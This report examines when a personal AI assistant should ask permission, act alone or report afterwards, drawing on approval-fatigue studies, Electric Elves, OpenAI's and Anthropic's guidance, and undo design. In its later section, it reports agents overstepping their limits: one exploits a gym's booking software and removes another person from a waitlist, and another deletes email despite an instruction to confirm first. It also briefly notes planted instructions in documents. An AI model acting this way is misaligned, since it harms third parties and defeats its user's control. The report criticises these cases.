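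Asking about a whole plan may get more attention than asking about each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. But the difference could also arise because a plan contains many steps. If a user had a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each step, she would reject 39 per cent of plans with 16 steps. She may also reject a plan to improve it, even if it contains no mistake.

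Still, a plan can reveal problems that are hard to see in separate prompts. Suppose the assistant wants to move the user's dentist appointment to Friday to make room for a meeting with Novak on Thursday. A prompt about the dentist alone looks routine. A plan that shows both changes lets her see that the assistant is moving her appointment for a meeting she never asked to reschedule.

A plan can also change during the work, and approval at the start doesn't cover those changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of only at the end. An assistant could show its plan first and come back to the user if the plan has to change.

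### What the user agrees to

Prompts often describe an action without its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 31 of them, a prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The user may not discover the effects later either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that what a coding agent does along the way may leave no trace in the finished code. In 80 of the 290 reports, there was no prompt to catch a mistake because the user had let the agent act without them, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds per session.

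For Novak's meeting, the prompt "Update calendar entry to Thursday 10:00?" is accurate but leaves out the main risk. A better prompt would be "Tell Sam Novak that Wednesday's contract meeting is moving to Thursday at ten? She may give away her Wednesday slot." The software should take the name and date from the calendar entry. If the assistant writes the text from memory and has confused the two Sams, the prompt may contain the same mistake, and the user would not see it.

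The important details also have to be in the main text. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 per cent of Chrome's identity warnings. Chrome named the specific error in its main text, and between 57 and 82 per cent of people ignored the warning, depending on the error. Firefox named the error only on a second screen, where the share of people who continued varied less, from 80 to 88 per cent across the common errors. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that prompts also make clear whether the user can reverse the action.

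Software can also enforce the rule that an approval covers only what the prompt showed. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes an employee's request for access to a company dashboard. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and her approval covers that one request and expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the connection fails and the agent resends the request, the system recognizes it and doesn't create a second one. For riskier requests, she confirms with something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint. Vuppala proposes this design but has no data on how well people use it.

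Under such a design, the user's approval to move Novak's meeting to Thursday at ten would lapse if someone else took that slot, and the assistant couldn't use it to move the meeting to eleven instead. That would prevent the reviewer's most common error, treating a vague request as permission for a specific action. But exact approvals mean more prompts, so a designer should keep them for steps with serious consequences. Asking for one each time the assistant renames a file would bring back the fatigue.

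The user also needs a way to show what she is refusing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. If she says no to Thursday at ten, she may mean that ten is too early or that she would rather call Novak herself. An assistant that receives only a "no" may propose Thursday at eleven, and each wrong guess adds another prompt.

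## How should an assistant's autonomy change with the task, the person and experience?

A user who has approved the same kind of calendar change thirty times may reasonably wonder why her assistant still asks. The assistant could ask less often as its record improves, or it could keep asking until she tells it to stop. Researchers call automation adaptive if the system changes its own level of autonomy and adaptable if the person changes it.

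An adaptive system needs something to trigger a change in its autonomy. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists critical events, the operator's performance and physiology, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. A personal assistant could respond to an event such as a cancelled flight, or to poor performance, for example when its user starts approving prompts within a second of seeing them.

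### Who should change the level?

In one experiment, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then ran it for four hours in noisy and quiet conditions. One group set the level of automation themselves. The system set it for the other two groups, responding to events in one and to people's performance in the other. No group clearly performed better, but the people who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and were more confident. Related experiments found that automation triggered by performance sometimes increased perceived workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because people were reminded that they were doing badly when the system took over.

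A small exploratory experiment on assembly work with a robot didn't consistently favor adaptable or adaptive control either, though variable conditions seemed to improve people's experience of the work. In *Teaming with Technology*, Jessica Johnson pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed in a healthier way when the changes responded to events or to the person's state and people could see what was happening. These results support letting the level of autonomy change, but they don't show that the system should be the one to change it.

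Adaptable control also comes in several forms. Sauer, Kao and colleagues (2011), in *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress*, assigned 60 people to designs with free, prompted or forced choice of the automation level. For an assistant, free choice would be a settings page, and forced choice a set of questions during installation. A prompted choice might be the message "You've approved my last thirty changes to private entries. Shall I stop asking about those?" Prompted choice probably suits personal assistants best, because the assistant keeps count, which people are bad at, and the user doesn't have to remember that a settings page exists.

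### Changes the user doesn't notice

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots lose track of what their automation is doing. A cockpit system has many modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. The pilot selects some modes directly, but the system can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot misses the change and still expects the old behavior, and the pilot may then give an instruction that suited the previous mode.

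An assistant can cause the same confusion. Suppose it has spent months drafting replies for its user to edit, and she has got used to dictating them carelessly: "Tell Novak her terms are silly but Thursday's fine." She hasn't needed to edit the last forty drafts, so the assistant starts sending replies itself. The next time she dictates a remark like that, she reasonably expects to see a draft first, but the remark goes straight to Novak.

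A NASA memorandum concludes that adaptive automation shares many human-factors problems with traditional automation and creates new ones. The assistant should at least announce a change in its autonomy before it takes effect and show the current mode where the user types her request.

The assistant should also treat increases and decreases in autonomy differently. An unexpected question takes a minute of the user's time, but she may lose a client if the assistant sends an email she didn't expect. It therefore makes sense to let the assistant reduce its own autonomy when it has doubts and require it to ask before increasing it. It still needs to tell the user about reductions, because if she boards a plane believing that it will rebook a missed connection, she needs to know if it has gone back to waiting for approval.

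### Electric Elves

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe how their research group used Electric Elves, the office system whose five-minute time-out led to decisions its users didn't want. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which could delay or cancel meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

Friday first learned from examples. Whenever it had to make a decision, it recorded a dozen or so facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two sets of rules, one for what to do and one for whether to ask.

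Early tests went well. But when a rule told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added the five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself, and then ran the system around the clock. It made four memorable mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its examples.
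- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed a meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

Friday asked the user because it wasn't competent to decide. The time-out failed because it let Friday decide anyway after five minutes, though a user's silence doesn't make an agent any better at deciding. The fifty delays, by contrast, each correctly followed a learned rule, but that rule ignored their combined effect on everyone else.

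The researchers replaced the time-out with planned sequences of steps, such as asking the user, waiting, postponing the meeting to gain time, asking again and only then deciding. To compare sequences, they calculated

value of a decision = its expected quality − the cost of waiting for it − the cost of any postponement

and averaged this over the times at which the user might reply. The table shows some of the values they calculated.

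| Sequence | Small meeting, user in her office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | About −2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ask, then decide alone | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, postpone, then decide alone | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative number comes from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so it shows little more than that this option should never be chosen. The other values show that asking is very valuable when the user is at her desk and adds nothing when she is away and unlikely to reply. Postponing the small meeting barely helps, and postponing the large one does real harm because many people have to change their plans. No single sequence is best in both situations.

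The simple model behind the table assumed that users stayed where they were. The working system accounted for their movements, and it often postponed a meeting before asking the user, because more information might soon arrive. It could not reschedule the same meeting a fourth time, and it asked before cancelling because a wrong cancellation would do a lot of harm.

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. None of the four serious mistakes recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. However, the developers were among the users, and there was no comparison group. The new version also included penalties that the researchers had set by hand, so the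 improvement may not be due to planning alone. Users also adapted to the agents, and some arrived at meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late.

Novak asked at nine to come on Thursday instead of Wednesday, and she needs an answer by noon. If the user were on a flight until two, a planned sequence would help here too. The assistant could ask the user at nine, wait until half past eleven, and then tell Novak that she will have an answer by three. It would ask the user again when the plane lands. If the user hasn't replied by three, the assistant would confirm Thursday only if it is sure enough, and otherwise keep the meeting on Wednesday. The message at half past eleven commits the user to very little, so the assistant needs less confidence to send it than to move the meeting. But it still needs permission to write to Novak, and Novak has to wait three more hours.

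### How long a record justifies acting unasked?

Electric Elves adjusted its autonomy to the situation but didn't calculate how much a good record should count. Earlier in this report, the assistant could act without asking a one-minute question if its chance of error was below 1 in 12 for a private calendar entry (L = 2), or below 1 in 70 when a client would hear about the change (L = 60). The assistant can estimate that chance from its record on similar tasks.

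Suppose that at the start every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. After some attempts, the probability that the next one will be wrong is

chance of an error = (errors so far + 1) ÷ (attempts so far + 2)

With no attempts, this is one half. After n successes and no errors, it is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which falls below 1 in 70 when n exceeds 68.

| Record | Private entry (L = 2) | Client notified (L = 60) |
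|---|---|---|
| No errors | 11 attempts | 69 attempts |
| One error | 23 attempts | 139 attempts |

One error roughly doubles the length of the track record the assistant needs. A user who moves one client meeting a week would wait 69 weeks for the assistant to qualify, or 139 weeks if it made one mistake. She could reasonably let it handle private entries within a month or two, but she may never have enough client meetings to justify giving it the same freedom with them.

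The user loses little if a cautious designer requires twice the minimum number of successes. After 69 successes, acting without asking saves her less than a second per request on average, because the expected damage from a mistake nearly equals the minute she would spend on the question. After 138, it saves her half a minute.

The starting assumption that a new assistant is wrong half the time is too pessimistic for most current products, but it matters mainly for minor mistakes. If earlier tests justify starting from an error rate of 10 per cent, and the developer counts those tests as eight extra successes, the assistant needs only 3 successes instead of 11 for private entries, but still needs 61 for client meetings.

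The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays the same, so an old model's record should not count in full for a new one. Successes on easy tasks don't justify acting on hard ones either, so the assistant has to consider the current request as well as its record. Suppose two in every hundred client requests are ambiguous, and the assistant gets half of those wrong and the rest right. Its overall error rate is 1 per cent, low enough to act on every request. But when the user mentions "Sam" and has two Sams in her calendar, the assistant has an even chance of being wrong.

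Narrower categories reduce this problem but accumulate cases slowly. A category such as "meetings with an ambiguous name and an outside client" may get only one case a year.

### Successes that nobody checked

The assistant's record is only as reliable as the checks on its actions. If the assistant counts every action without a complaint as a success, it will also count the mistakes the user didn't notice.

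If she notices only a fraction d of the assistant's mistakes, her silence is weaker evidence, and the assistant needs roughly 1/d times as many apparent successes. No number is enough if she never looks. For client meetings, it needs about 139 if she notices half of the mistakes and about 513 if she notices 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.

Approvals given by reflex are no better as evidence than silence. A clarifying question produces better evidence if the assistant records its guess before asking "Patel or Novak?" and then compares the guess with the user's answer. The user doesn't see the guess, so it can't influence her.

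Once the assistant stops asking, it no longer gets this evidence. It could continue to ask about one request in twenty, chosen at random, which would take an average of three seconds per request if each question takes a minute. Many users would accept that to find out whether the assistant can still be trusted to act on its own, though the occasional question will seem odd unless the assistant explains why it is asking.

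An assistant that learns when to offer help can run out of evidence in the opposite way. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) describe Coco, a desktop assistant that monitors the screen and learns from whether users accept or reject its offers. They warn that such a system may learn to offer help less often, so it receives fewer reactions and never detects that it now offers too little. Coco therefore looks back for moments when the user seemed stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. These moments show only that the user might have welcomed help.

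In a week-long study with 10 people, Coco's F1 score for judging when to step in rose from 0.199 to 0.515. A perfect score of 1 requires stepping in at every right moment and making no unwanted offers, so Coco improved a great deal but was still often wrong. The study was too short to show whether Coco would eventually step in too rarely.

### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest dataset on how people change an agent's autonomy. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before the automated reviewer became available. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full auto-approval, so the agent never had to wait for permission. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

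Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. A user who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one. Once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would rise even if she paid no more attention. The default setting required approval, so some users may have needed time to find the setting they had wanted all along. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. The figures also don't show how many mistakes the experienced users missed.

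The agent also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When Anthropic had Claude classify its reasons for stopping, the most common was to offer a choice between approaches, at 35 per cent. Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 per cent were to get approval. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

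Experience with the assistant differs from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. Claude rated people's expertise in the particular task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. It based the ratings partly on how precise people's instructions were, and precise instructions also let an agent do more before it needs help, so the expertise ratings and action counts overlap.

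The same person may therefore want the assistant to have different amounts of autonomy for different tasks. A user who has handled clients for ten years can give precise instructions about Novak's contract and will notice if the assistant gets them wrong. If she knows nothing about tax, she can't catch the assistant's mistakes on her tax return, so approving each entry won't protect her. She would do better to have an accountant check the return.

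Software also suits supervision by interruption unusually well, because people can test a program before they release it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took through its programming interface were irreversible. For a personal assistant that sends email all day, a much larger share would be irreversible, so its users have less reason to move from approving actions to interrupting them.

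### Different rules for different parts of life

People's wishes also vary with the subject. In a 2025 study of data permissions for AI agents, about 56 per cent of people chose automatic sharing for entertainment and about 22 per cent for finance. A designer could reasonably give the two areas different defaults, but sharing entertainment data automatically would still be wrong for about 44 per cent of people, and asking before sharing financial data would annoy about a fifth. These figures also cover only data sharing, and someone who lets an assistant tell a cinema her age may not want it to buy the tickets.

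A task's subject alone doesn't determine what a situation means to the user. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a model they haven't tested. It distinguishes the observable scene from the meaning a person gives it, so the same living room can be her own home or somebody else's. Similarly, an empty Thursday afternoon in her calendar may be free time or time she has deliberately kept clear.

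An assistant that remembered its user's reactions could learn such differences. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four simulated users based on characters from two American television comedies. Each user had 14 kinds of preference about how the assistant should behave, such as how much it should do alone and whether it should contact them first. These preferences could differ between work and private life. Over 99 sessions covering four simulated months, the users showed their preferences only through their reactions.

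| What the assistant had | Right setting at the end | Right in both work and private life, where they differed | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search through stored conversations or extracted memories (three systems) | About 50% | 20–22% | 11–15% |
| A summary file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Random choices would have been right 45.2 per cent of the time, so the assistants learned little from months of reactions. The models could follow a stated preference, since they selected the right setting almost every time the researchers told them what it was.

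The search systems failed mainly because they used the user's latest message as the query, which brought up earlier conversations on the same subject instead of the user's relevant preferences. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. When a similar situation arose, one system found the reminder but not the objection, and the assistant again chose to take the initiative. Search gave the assistant a relevant preference in 7 of 334 sampled cases, while the summary file contained one in 60 of 111.

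The summary file led the assistant to apply preferences too widely. In a private conversation, one user asked the assistant to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, so the assistant also followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks organized together.

Models also didn't always behave correctly after selecting the right setting. For the five hardest settings, such as giving short answers or asking for information step by step, they behaved as requested in only 60 per cent of the cases where they had selected the right one. Because the benchmark uses television characters, it can't show how often real people want different treatment at work and at home. It tests whether assistants could respect such differences if they exist, and so far they mostly fail.

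### Learned settings or explicit rules?

An explicit rule takes effect immediately and needs no examples. Electric Elves let users write such rules. Some users forbade their agents to reschedule meetings to lunchtime. Others barred their agents from deciding alone in some situations, such as when the user was in the office at the time of a meeting and knew they would answer if asked. The planner looked for the best sequence of steps that obeyed these rules, and it avoided steps that might lead to a situation where every option was forbidden.

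But a user can write rules only for cases she thinks of, and writing rules in advance didn't protect people well in Yan's experiment. Learned settings can cover small habits nobody would bother to write down, such as leaving ten minutes between calls. They are least reliable for rare events, because the assistant has few examples to learn from. Some of those events are also the most serious. The Friday that cancelled the director's meeting, for example, had learned from too few cases.

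Learning therefore suits frequent actions that are easy to undo, and explicit rules suit rare or harmful ones. An assistant can also propose a learned pattern as a rule: "You've moved my last six lunchtime bookings. Shall I keep lunch free?" If the user agrees, she knows the rule exists and can change it later. A pattern that stays hidden in the assistant's memory could cause the mode confusion described earlier.

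Some decisions need no learning. The Electric Elves team used the same elaborate planner to decide when to stop taking offers to present at research meetings. They then noticed that the situation hardly varied from week to week and replaced the planner with three lines of code, which stopped taking offers at nearly the same times.

### When preferences go stale

Preferences change, and the assistant may not notice. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of a user who has always wanted detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, the assistant encounters a sentence asking for short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, or may want brevity only in daily meetings. The sentence may also be sarcasm after a long answer, or an attacker may have planted it in a document the assistant read.

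Their system keeps preferences in three groups that fade at different speeds. In simplified form,

remaining weight = exp(−γ × days since the last confirmation)

where γ is 0.01 for stable values, 0.1 for preferences tied to a project or setting, and 0.5 for passing goals. After two weeks without confirmation, a stable value keeps 87 per cent of its weight, a project preference keeps 25 per cent, and a passing goal keeps almost nothing. When new evidence conflicts with an old preference, the system can keep the old one, replace it, limit it to one setting, add a new one, hold the new claim until something confirms it, or ask the user. The researchers set it to ask at most once in every twelve interactions.

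In tests on simulated conversations, CAPTURE adopted 83.5 per cent of genuine changes and accepted 8.9 per cent of remarks that should have changed nothing. A simpler memory that favored recent statements adopted 85.7 per cent of the genuine changes but accepted 41.2 per cent of the other remarks. CAPTURE was trained on conversations from the same generator that produced the tests, which probably helped.

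A track record also goes stale. If the assistant moves one client meeting a week and each success counts for 1 per cent less every week, it needs 114 successes in a row, instead of 69, to qualify to act unasked on client meetings. If each success loses 2 per cent a week, the record can never count for more than 50 fresh successes, so the assistant will never qualify.

Permission to do something risky may be right to fade over time, since a user can always renew it. But prohibitions shouldn't fade. If a user tells her assistant never to write to a former business partner, and it obeys, she may have no reason to mention him again, so a memory that discounts whatever she hasn't confirmed recently would slowly weaken the rule.

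## When may an assistant act without asking or without telling?

A user can give her assistant explicit instructions, such as not to write to a former business partner, but she will never mention most of the steps it takes. For each of those steps, the assistant has to decide whether to ask her first and whether to tell her afterwards. These are separate decisions, and a good reason to act without asking often doesn't justify not telling her.

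An assistant can act without asking if the user has already given permission, if her answer is unlikely to change what it does, or if waiting would do more harm than a mistake. It may still need to tell her what it did. If she tells it to find a new time for her dentist appointment, it has no reason to ask again, but it has to tell her the new time. An action that needed her approval, on the other hand, may not need a report. If she has approved the exact text of an email to Sam Novak, the assistant only needs to tell her if sending fails.

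| | Tells the user afterwards | Doesn't tell her |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks first** | Books a flight, then passes on the confirmed times | Sends an email whose exact text she approved |
| **Doesn't ask** | Moves a private calendar entry as instructed | Reads the calendar to find a free slot |

### What a report is worth

A report can save the user time if it leads her to correct a mistake early. Suppose e is the chance that the assistant made a mistake, d is the share of mistakes she notices when she reads a report, R is the number of minutes an early correction saves, and r is the number of minutes the report takes to read. Then

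gain from a report = d × e × R − r

If there is a 2 per cent chance that the assistant wrongly moved Novak's meeting, and finding out within the hour rather than on Wednesday would save 50 minutes, a report saves an attentive reader one minute on average. Reading it takes her perhaps ten seconds. For a renamed file, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that takes two minutes to sort out, the report saves 1.2 seconds on average. Reading it would take longer than that, so the assistant should record the change in a log instead.

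The formula counts only corrections, but a user also has to answer for what her assistant does. If Novak phones to say that Thursday suits her, a user who hasn't heard about the move will look foolish, even though the assistant was right to make it. An assistant should therefore report anything that another person will take to be the user's own act, even when it is sure the act was correct.

Some silent actions change nothing outside the assistant but affect what it does later. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, compared the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects, including AI companions and task assistants. The companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user, and nothing in the conversation reveals that this is happening. A task assistant might also note, after two cancelled meetings with Sam Patel, that the user avoids him, and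 later use that note to decide whose meeting to move. A message about every note would be tiresome, but the user should be able to read the notes and delete them.

### Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should control software directly or hand work over to it. Shneiderman favored what he called direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once, as when they drag a file into a folder. Maes, who had helped design the calendar and mail agent with a "do-it" threshold, argued for agents that do work for the user.

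The two Sams illustrate the case for Shneiderman's side. A user who moves the meeting by hand sees both of them on the screen, so the software doesn't have to guess which one she means. If her hand slips, she sees the entry land on the wrong day and drags it back. She also knows before she acts what will happen, and it is clear who is responsible. A good display may even make delegation pointless, since she can spot a free hour on a weekly calendar faster than she can describe what she wants.

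But someone who controls everything directly has to start every action and be there while it happens. A better interface makes each action easier but doesn't reduce the number of actions, and nobody can watch a mailbox all night in case an airline cancels a flight. People also don't want to learn every program they depend on, and they would rather not do some chores, however pleasant the software. The strongest argument on Maes's side is that an assistant that shows its user every step and waits for her approval leaves her with most of the work.

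The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly address separate questions, whether the assistant should ask first and whether it should tell the user afterwards. Maes gives a good reason not to ask but little reason to hide the result, since reading that a meeting has moved takes far less effort than moving it. An assistant that acts first and shows the user afterwards can still provide much of what Shneiderman wanted, such as visible results and easy reversal.

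However, a report doesn't let the user foresee the action. This hardly matters for a private calendar entry that she can drag back, but it matters a great deal for a message to Novak. Shneiderman's objection is therefore strongest when the user can't undo the action.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lets an assistant work alone within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI added these rules in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to them in the December 2025 or August 2026 updates, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

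In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to go ahead and book a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. The assistant first replies with a summary that includes the dates, non-stop flights, three nights in a hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for finishing the job. Once the user agrees, the assistant can make all the bookings without further questions.

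The user never mentioned a budget or non-stop flights, so the summary lets her correct the assistant's assumptions before it spends any money. One question also replaces several approval prompts. OpenAI warns that if the assistant's scope is so narrow that users must keep confirming trivial actions, they could learn to confirm everything automatically. The browser and coding studies suggest the same approval fatigue.

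The assistant may not go outside the limits of its scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. If the only good itinerary costs $4,100, it has to ask. Every scope also needs an end time, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. Any other agent it gives work to must keep to the same limits.

Within the scope, OpenAI wants the assistant to keep side effects small and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, especially ones it can reverse without the user's help. Side effects include buying a ticket, sending an email, deleting a file and making a web request that contains private data. In one example, a web page offers to check a user's eligibility for a tax credit if the assistant puts her social security number and income into the page's address. Just loading that address would send both to a stranger.

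OpenAI's email example is harder to judge. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer to show her the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to offer to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. She might reasonably object that she has already said "delete". The assistant could avoid asking by archiving the emails at once, telling her so and offering to delete them later. It would have to tell her, because otherwise she would believe they were gone.

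ChatGPT agent and dots add their own approval checks before steps such as purchases.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense where mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If it notices other bugs while fixing one for a user, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, a calendar assistant that notices a clash on Friday while moving Thursday's meeting should mention the clash and leave Friday alone.

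The constitution also covers pausing, reversible choices and destructive actions, so the two companies have much the same concerns. Their guidance differs in how easily anyone can check the result. Software can check a booking against a $4,000 budget more easily than it can test whether a request was "genuinely ambiguous", and a user can't predict from that phrase whether the assistant will ask about "Sam". But a budget won't catch a problem nobody thought to write down, such as a hotel that is cheap because it is next to a building site.

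In practice, OpenAI also relies on judgment. When its models are still uncertain, they should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible situations, and they should avoid trivial questions. In the case of the two Sams, no single action would be acceptable for both, so the assistant should look for more evidence or ask.

The companies also seem to differ on when an assistant should do nothing. OpenAI tells its models to do nothing by default if two of its highest-level rules conflict. Anthropic says an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, though it also thinks obeying a genuine request from Anthropic to stop will rarely do harm. Conflicts between OpenAI's highest-level rules should be rare in calendar work, so Anthropic's warning is more relevant here. If Novak needs an answer by noon and the assistant waits until one o'clock without telling its user,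 it has made a decision for them.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### The gym and the mailbox

In August 2026, an Australian man asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal agents, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. By the man's account, which The Indian Express reported, the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed a person ahead of him on the list. He had not authorized it to get a place by any means necessary.

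This agent interpreted its request far too liberally and failed the person it removed. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the interests and wellbeing of both the people it acts for and everyone else it affects. OpenAI's rules don't apply to Claude, but the same behavior would have broken several of them. Under those rules, an assistant may not hack unless its instructions explicitly authorize it, and it should prefer approaches that cause little disruption to people other than the user.

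Asking first could have prevented the removal only if the man had refused. If he had said yes, removing the person ahead of him would still have been wrong, because that place in the queue wasn't his to give away. A user's approval can settle only what the user has a right to decide. Reporting the removal afterwards would have helped the other person only if the man then acted on the report.

The case also shows a weakness in calculations that count everything in minutes. Adding Novak's lost hour to the harm of a wrong move makes an assistant more careful with her time. But if the other gym member's place is also counted in minutes, a user's strong enough desire for the class can outweigh it. An assistant should treat other people's bookings, money and private information as limits on what it may do, and use the calculation only to choose among the actions those limits allow.

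Users can prevent some mistakes by giving an agent less access. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI paper, notes that a user can decline to let an agent make purchases, and that the company deploying it can prevent it from acting without explicit approval. The first measure would not have helped at the gym, because the agent found a way to do things nobody had given it permission to do.

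Permissions that the user did grant can also combine in ways she didn't expect. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that is allowed to read a company's customer records and write to its marketing system. Each permission is legitimate, but when the agent copies a customer's data into the marketing system, it uses the data in a way the customer never agreed to. Similarly, a personal assistant that can read contacts and fill in forms might give Novak's mobile number to a caterer, possibly without the user or Novak ever finding out.

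According to reports from February 2026, another OpenClaw agent deleted a researcher's email despite an instruction to confirm first. If the reports are right, the agent broke an explicit limit on when it could act, and OpenAI's rules allow no exception to such a limit. The instruction they describe was clear and required no judgment to interpret, so clearer guidance about when to ask would hardly have helped.

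Enforcing the limit in code would have prevented the deletions. Feng, Xiao and Shen found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or only a prompt enforces it. A limit in a prompt holds only if the model applies it correctly every time. With enforcement in code, the program that connects the agent to the mailbox rejects every deletion unless the user has approved it for those messages, so a model that has lost track of the instruction still can't delete them. The researchers read the projects' code without running it, so they didn't measure how often limits in prompts fail. OpenAI's proposal to record a scope in fields such as the permitted tools and the maximum cost would make such enforcement easier.

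A command to stop needs enforcement too. According to ITPro, an agent's access key may remain valid for hours after someone withdraws the permission behind it. A stop button should block the agent's next action directly, because a message asking the model to stop may arrive after the damage is done or have no effect.

### Drafts and delays

The assistant can do nearly all the work of replying to Novak without asking if it leaves the reply in the mailbox as a draft, since nothing reaches her until the user sends it. But drafts depend on the user coming back. If the user finds twenty of them at the end of the day, Novak has gone without an answer since morning, and the user may send all twenty without reading them properly.

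With delayed sending, she doesn't need to act. The assistant finishes the message, and the mail program holds it for a set time, then sends it unless she stops it. Many email programs have an "undo" button that works this way, by cancelling a message that hasn't been sent yet.

Such delays are often only a few seconds long. That is enough for someone who presses "send" and immediately sees that she has forgotten the attachment, but it does little for a user whose assistant sends the message while she is doing something else. Suppose she looks at her phone at random moments, on average every 20 minutes. The chance that she looks at least once during a delay of t minutes is

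chance of looking in time = 1 − exp(−t ÷ 20)

The chance that the user looks before the delay ends is 2.5 per cent for a delay of 30 seconds, 39 per cent for ten minutes and 95 per cent for an hour. She also has to notice the mistake when she looks. An hour's delay does no harm to a routine reply, but it may be too long for someone waiting at an airport. The countdown should also pause while the user is asleep or on a plane, because she cannot look then.

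### What undo can't restore

Undo happens after an action takes effect, so the assistant has to prepare for it beforehand. OpenAI recommends backing things up before an irreversible step, trying the step out first, and recording what the assistant did and how to reverse it. For example, before the assistant moves a meeting, it can save the old time, the guest list and the notes. If it also changed a room booking and a taxi, it should record the three changes as a group so it can reverse them together, because moving only the meeting back would leave the user with a taxi on the wrong day.

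Shape of AI, a library of design patterns for AI products, recommends strong confirmation for irreversible actions, and light checks or confirmation after the fact for actions that are easy to undo. That is sensible, but software can easily restore a record without undoing the action's effects.

Undo can restore data, but it can't change what people have learned or done in the meantime. A message that someone has read is the clearest example. Suppose the assistant attaches the wrong file to an email, and Novak receives the user's notes on the lowest fee the user would accept. Even if the user could delete the email from Novak's mailbox, Novak would still know the figure. An apology might only draw attention to it.

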